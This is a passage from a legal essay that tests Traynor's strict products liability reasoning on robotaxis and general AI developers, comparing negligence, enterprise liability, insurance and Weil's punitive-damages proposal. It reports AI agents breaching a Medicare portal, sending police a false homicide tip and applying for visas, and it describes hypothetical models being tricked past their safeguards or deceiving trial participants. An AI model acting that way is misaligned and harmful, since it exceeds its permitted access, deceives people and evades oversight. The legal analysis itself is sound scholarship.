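These sums are too pessimistic because they count all the added compensation as duplication. An injured person with no disability cover gets protection she did not have before. The argument that the people protected by strict liability end up paying for it also applies less clearly to pedestrians, since those who never take a robotaxi pay no fares.

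Logue counters that health and disability insurance does little to encourage prevention, because insurers don't adjust their premiums to the AI products their customers use. A passenger who chooses the more dangerous of two robotaxi companies pays the same health premium either way, so she has little financial reason to demand the safer one. In the example, negligence law leaves victims and their insurers with $8 million a year in injury costs, so the fare is 8 cents a mile too low. People then take some trips that are not worth their full cost.

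This shows that relying on victims' own insurance has a cost, but not that the cost is larger than that of the duplication. In his 2019 article for the Cato Institute, Logue conceded that medical cover is almost certainly much more expensive through car insurers than through health insurers, who specialize in controlling wasteful treatment. The dispute is therefore largely empirical, and depends on how much safer strict liability would make the cars and how cheaply a scheme could pay claims.

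### Proof from vehicle logs

The example also assumes that only half the victims with a valid negligence claim can prove it. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks scholars have been too pessimistic about victims' chances of proving negligence. In December 2017 a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes in San Francisco at twelve miles an hour. When a minivan ahead slowed down, the car moved back and hit Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently.

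Casey argues that a court can resolve such a case without finding the faulty line of code. The vehicle's data logs record the accident in detail, and a jury can infer fault from them, as under res ipsa loquitur. This is close to Gibson's reasoning for the Escola majority, though the evidence is much better.

Better proof of negligence could remove the main safety argument for strict liability. Under negligence law, the robotaxi company will buy the upgrade once it expects to lose more than 30 of the 40 valid claims, because its expected damages then exceed the upgrade's $3 million cost. Once it does, it is no longer negligent and owes nothing to the other 60 victims. Strict liability would then make nobody safer, and its supporters would have to defend it on loss spreading alone.

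Courts have already allowed such inferences about software. According to Vladeck, Toyota received about 60,000 complaints that its cars had accelerated on their own. In 2013 a federal court in California let an injury claim proceed even though the plaintiff could not identify a precise software defect. Vladeck also admits that there may be no completely inexplicable crashes, since a driverless car constantly monitors its own performance.

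But a log is better at showing what a car did than what its maker should have done. It might show that the sensors detected Mrs. Arnold at twelve feet, but not whether a better sensor was available at a reasonable price. Vladeck expects a victim to need an engineer and probably an economist to prove that, which may cost more than a claim for a modest injury is worth. The company also holds the log, and Traynor had complained in 1944 that the defendant held the evidence. Casey's approach therefore works best when the driving error is obvious and the victim has a right to see the data.

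### Machines that are safer than people

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The remaining 18% includes crashes that other drivers caused. Many people could still be injured each year if driverless cars replaced human drivers everywhere. Vladeck cites 2.2 million traffic injuries in the United States in 2011, and 18% of that is about 400,000. This estimate is rough because Waymo's routes are not typical of all American driving.

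Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, cites Traynor's Escola concurrence twice but argues against strict liability for a manufacturer that proves its system is safer on average than a person. He would hold that manufacturer liable only for negligence, and the court would judge what the computer did, not how the company designed it. So if a car that is safer overall is bad at seeing white vehicles, and it hits one that a reasonable driver would have avoided, the manufacturer would still have to pay. Strict liability would return if the safety claim turned out to be false.

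Abbott supports this with a calculation. A human driver who causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer that causes one per billion will together cause 110 deaths if each drives ten billion miles. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20. He concludes that once machines are safer than people, the law should prioritize speeding up their adoption over perfecting them.

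That conclusion holds only if strict liability slows adoption meaningfully. Suppose the invented fleet has Waymo's safety advantage, so that human drivers would cause about 556 injuries over the same 100 million miles. Strict liability prevents 40 injuries through the upgrade, but it would do more harm than good if the extra cost left more than about 8% of those miles to human drivers. Fares would have to cover 9 cents a mile instead of 2, which would raise a fare of $2 a mile by 3.5%. That increase seems unlikely to drive away so many passengers, though a small company facing unpredictable verdicts might never launch a service.

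Abbott also overstates the disadvantage that machines face now. He writes that the law judges human errors by negligence and the same errors by computers under strict liability, but the victim of a computer's error still has to prove a defect. His own rule would also let the robotaxi company skip the upgrade and owe nothing for many of the 40 preventable injuries, because a reasonable human driver would not have avoided them either.

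His concern is strongest if strict liability applies only to driverless cars. Logue's 2019 plan avoids this by covering all new cars. At the injury rates in the example, crashes would add about 56 cents a mile to the cost of human driving, while the robotaxi company would pay 9 cents a mile, including the upgrade. Strict liability would then encourage people to switch to the safer robotaxis.

Once automation is safer and practical to use, Abbott would put a different kind of pressure on human drivers by judging them against what a computer would have done. Reuther escaped liability in 1957 because no human could have stopped in time. Under Abbott's standard, he would have to pay Mrs. Arnold if he could reasonably have used a self-driving car that would have stopped in time.

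## Extending the argument to AI developers, and where it fails

A robotaxi company runs its own cars, and their accidents mostly injure people on the road. A general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is more like an ingredient. After a developer trains it, other businesses, called deployers, build it into products that answer customers, write software or act as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Developers and deployers both influence what the model does, and Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American law has few precedents on which of them pays when an agent causes damage.

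In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach is a hard test for Traynor's arguments. An Australian court would have no reason to follow a Californian concurrence from 1944, but most of his arguments do not depend on where an accident happens.

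### Secrecy, opacity and trust

Traynor's argument about proof is stronger for AI than it was for bottles. Developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did, they keep their training methods secret, and they usually hold the logs. In its summary of a model state bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes much the same point as Traynor: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." The Australian government could not investigate a breach it did not know about, and even in September it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn the agent's instructions. A right to see the logs would solve part of this problem, as it would for cars. But if the developer can't explain the behavior either, the logs may record everything the agent did without revealing a careless decision behind it.

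Traynor's complaint about juries carries over for the same reason. Res ipsa loquitur fits exploding bottles better than it fits AI agents, since agents built by careful companies may well break into computer systems because nobody yet knows how to reliably train them not to. A jury that found OpenAI negligent just because the breach happened would be imposing strict liability while calling it negligence.

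The goal of preventing harm also supports holding the developer liable. A fix to the agent protects every website it might visit, though Medicare could presumably have secured its portal better and has to keep out human hackers anyway. Some of the fixes are also fairly simple. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US government bodies urged developers that month to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to block their access to monitoring systems.

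The argument from trust works well for people who use chatbots, since they cannot inspect a model and largely rely on its maker's name. It does not help Medicare, which was not relying on the agent that broke in.

The warranty argument needs more adjustment. Traynor's shopkeeper could not test a sealed package but could recover the loss from the manufacturer. A startup that builds on another company's model can't test much of it either, and it may have signed a contract that makes it bear the loss. A second piece of model legislation, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would void contracts that shift liability away from the developers of the most powerful models. Traynor likewise did not want liability for a dangerous product to depend on contract law.

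### When the model works as trained

Traynor's rule requires a defect, and it is hard to say what a defect in a model would be. Every copy of a model is the same, so manufacturing defects, where his argument was strongest, rarely arise. Developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and a court could treat a departure from one as a kind of manufacturing defect. But that would give companies a reason to write vague descriptions instead of ambitious ones.

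The remaining category is design defects, for which the Third Restatement requires plaintiffs to show a reasonable alternative design. This is very difficult for the model itself, because training that fixes one failure can cause others, and nobody can be sure of the result without doing the training.

One reply is to look for the defect in the safeguards around the model. The Future of Life Institute's products bill would have courts weigh factors such as whether humans can control the model. For an agent with unrestricted network access, an obvious alternative design is the same agent with restricted access. California's other test, based on what an ordinary consumer would expect, also helps, since few people expect software to break into a health database while doing its work. So a court could probably find a defect in the Medicare case without stretching the idea much.

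Misuse is a harder case. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard safety training and testing before releasing a model, but someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. If no competitor could have done better, the victims cannot point to a safer design. They might argue that the company should not have released the model at all, but courts rarely consider that question. Weil observes that courts likewise ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether his trip was worth the risk to others.

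### Changes after release

Traynor excluded injuries that could not be traced to the product "as it reached the market". Deployers routinely change models after release by giving them further training, new instructions and access to tools. A bank that connects a model to its payment system, for example, creates a danger that did not exist when the model was released.

The usual reply is to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the change. The Future of Life Institute's products bill treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also let courts hold developers and deployers jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either, and the two would then divide the sum according to what each contributed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate,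 would make a deployer liable if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it.

Foreseeability is a rather generous test for victims, because developers expect nearly every kind of change. But many models run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor them, update them or switch them off. The Fresno bottler had no such power over a bottle in Tiny's Waffle Shop. Traynor's limit makes less sense for these models than it did for bottles, because the developer keeps some control over them.

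The reply is weaker for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and alter. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of open-sourced or stolen weights. This would give developers a strong reason to guard their weights. It might also end the release of open models, because a developer cannot monitor strangers' computers or charge them for the risk.

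In the Medicare case, much depends on who was running the agent. If a customer was, OpenAI could argue that the customer's instructions caused the breach. If OpenAI was running it for its own purposes, nobody else had altered it, but no product had reached the market either. This second situation is not unusual. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip and tried to apply for visas on a State Department website. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the tip came during testing. Traynor's rule for sellers does not literally cover such cases, but his arguments from prevention and proof fully apply.

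### Victims who bought nothing

Many people harmed by AI never bought or used it, but this is the least serious difficulty. Escola had not bought the bottle, and in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) the California Supreme Court extended strict products liability to bystanders, reasoning that they need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product.

The kind of harm matters more. Traynor's *Escola* concurrence was about physical injuries, and in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965) he refused to extend strict liability to purely financial losses. The truck buyer in that case recovered his lost profits under an express warranty, but Traynor thought a manufacturer should not have to insure every customer's business expectations. Under that rule, strict liability would not normally cover harm from a chatbot's bad tax advice or a leaked medical file.

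Legislatures can change the limits of liability, and AI gives them some reason to. Geistfeld's complaint that liability duplicates victims' own insurance is weaker for AI, since few people are insured against a privacy breach or a chatbot's bad advice. But some harms have no identifiable victim to sue. Weil (2024) accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that tort law cannot deal with election interference, or with a company whose published research pushes its rivals into releasing unsafe models.

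The Medicare breach had minor direct effects, so it was not the "overwhelming misfortune" Traynor had in mind. The Australian government can spread the cost of repairing a portal over its taxpayers about as well as OpenAI can spread it over its customers. Traynor's insurance argument therefore gives almost no reason to make OpenAI pay. The argument from prevention does give a reason, because a company that pays nothing for minor break-ins has less incentive to stop its agents from committing them.

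### Losses that arrive together

Suppose a million people use an AI adviser, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of losing $10,000 through its mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, about 1,000 people lose a total of $10 million each year, which an annual charge of $10 per user would cover. Now suppose the losses come from a single flaw that hits all million users at once, but only one year in a thousand. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the flaw hits, the losses total $10 billion.

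Traynor assumed something like independent injuries when he wrote that the risk of injury is constant even though each injury is haphazard. General AI models can cause correlated injuries, because thousands of products may share one model and its flaws.

Logue excludes financial and legal AI from his enterprise liability scheme largely because of correlated losses. An investment adviser that takes sensible precautions still can't prevent a market fall, which causes all its clients to lose money together. Higher fees wouldn't spread the loss, since the clients who pay them are the ones who lost money. Logue would instead hold AI advisers to a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty to the client, with strict liability only for failures of execution, presumably including buying the wrong shares. This reasoning is less convincing for legal work than for investments. One badly drafted lease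 does not make other leases fail, though a model that repeats the same error in 50,000 leases would also cause correlated losses.

Traynor's premise that the manufacturer can insure the risk needs evidence in the case of AI, because insurers have started to limit their exposure. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The risk may still be insurable, since insurers often exclude a new risk from general policies and then sell separate cover for it, as they did with cyber attacks.

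Some losses are also too large for the company to pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance, and its model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safety measure that costs $200 million would halve that chance, preventing $1 billion of expected harm. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so the measure saves it only $50 million in expected damages, and it has no financial reason to adopt the measure. Such a company is judgment-proof. Strict liability does not help, because the company's assets and insurance limit what it pays under any rule. For catastrophes, Traynor's argument from prevention therefore fails along with his argument from insurance.

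### Weil's different route

Weil's proposal avoids most of these difficulties by starting from a different part of tort law. People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers are strictly liable for the harm that makes those activities dangerous, however careful they are. The victim does not have to show a defect or a sale. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of frontier AI (the most advanced models) the same way. His 2024 Lawfare article never mentions Escola, and in it he values liability mainly for preventing harm, not for compensating victims.

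The law reserves this category for uncommon activities, and using AI is now very common. Weil can answer that only a few companies train frontier models. The rule also applies only to harms that come from the activity's special danger. A break-in by an autonomous agent seems to qualify, but a chatbot's mistake about a refund does not.

To account for the risk of catastrophe, Weil also proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

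This charges the company for a risk while it can still pay. But $2 billion is enough only if the company was almost certain to face such a lawsuit. If the chance was 10%, the company expected to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that near misses must be far more common than catastrophes for this to work. If there are 1,000 near misses for each $1 trillion catastrophe, damages of $1 billion per case would cover the risk, but if there are only ten, damages would have to be $100 billion per case, which would bankrupt most companies.

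The incidents of 2026 suggest that small failures are fairly common, which is encouraging for Weil's plan. But a near miss produces no damages unless somebody has suffered enough harm to sue. The Medicare breach may be an example of a warning that would cost the developer little in court. American courts would also resist awards as large as the one in Weil's example, which multiplies the compensation by 200. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few multiples of ten or more would be constitutional. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, so Weil would need courts or legislatures to change that rule.

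He would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with a minimum that rises as models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy its model. This directly addresses the problem of judgment-proof companies. But if insurers refuse to cover AI at all, the requirement becomes close to a ban, and insurers would be imposing it without any public decision.

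### Whether tort law should lead

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. By his account, they doubt tort law can handle very large harms and worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. He says they also think courts change the law too slowly and reckless developers may ignore the threat of lawsuits. Weil replies that a legislature could enact strict liability in advance, and that compulsory insurance would involve a more cautious decision-maker.

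Weil concedes a lot in these replies. A government that sets insurance minimums according to what a model can do needs officials who can assess models, and he calls this "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. His stronger argument is that regulators must estimate the same risks earlier and with less evidence than a jury would have. They can also require only the precautions they know about, whereas strict liability rewards a company for inventing better ones.

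His critics also suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. It requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears the risk of losses above the cap. Cristian Trout develops this idea in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophe, and require them to insure that liability. Because the liability is exclusive, victims would not have to work out whether the developer or deployer was responsible. Trout expects insurers to study the risks and monitor their customers, but he does not offer the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

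Weil objects that a cap defeats the purpose, because developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He leaves open whether Price-Anderson was right for nuclear power, where regulators at least know how to make plants safe. He thinks that approach makes no sense for frontier AI, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. This is a strong objection to relying on a cap and regulation together. It is weaker against the cap alone, because a judgment-proof developer's liability is already limited to what it can pay. A cap set at or above that level, with insurance behind it, would guarantee victims more money without weakening the developer's incentives.

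A model by the economists Yongmin Chen and Hua, published in *The Economic Journal*, partly supports each side. It assumes that AI products cause ordinary losses and also carry a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy, and can leave society better off even if it reduces research, which supports the idea behind Weil's punitive damages. A well-designed liability rule leads to efficient decisions when research makes AI safer in general, but if research targets only the extreme risk, liability cannot achieve full efficiency and regulation can do better. This is probably because such research doesn't reduce the ordinary losses the company pays for. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing ordinary harms may do little about catastrophes, and the model suggests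 that this concession matters a lot.

### Rules in force and proposed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law will keep AI safer than new rules would. Stanciuc reports doubts about this. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

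So far the courts have kept to the defect rule. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app. A federal trial judge in Florida treated the app as a product insofar as her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents the decision as part of a significant shift in judicial thinking. It may be, but the ruling came before trial and does not bind other courts.

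The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive also keeps the defect requirement. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It addresses several of the difficulties above. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused after sale by software updates they control. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the destruction or corruption of personal data. It probably wouldn't cover a breach like Medicare's if the breach only exposed data.

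American bills vary much more. A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is essentially a negligence rule. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the proposal includes criminal liability. The AI LEAD Act treats AI systems as products and bases liability largely on defects and reasonable care.

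Two other proposals go further than Traynor did. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make lawsuits by third parties easier. New Jersey's bill A5607, which classifies chatbots as ordinary consumer products, would require chatbot providers to ensure that their products do not injure users. According to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, taking all reasonable care would be no defense, and businesses that merely distribute a chatbot would also be liable. Read literally, the bill would impose full enterprise liability for injuries to users, but it would do nothing for a bystander such as Medicare. It passed its first committee by 5 votes to 1, with one abstention, and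 was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

The American Law Institute's project on AI is unlikely to recommend anything as broad as the New Jersey bill, because its reporter, Geistfeld, has doubts about strict enterprise liability. The institute's recommendations will not bind courts, but section 402A was not binding either, and it spread Traynor's rule to most of the country within a decade.
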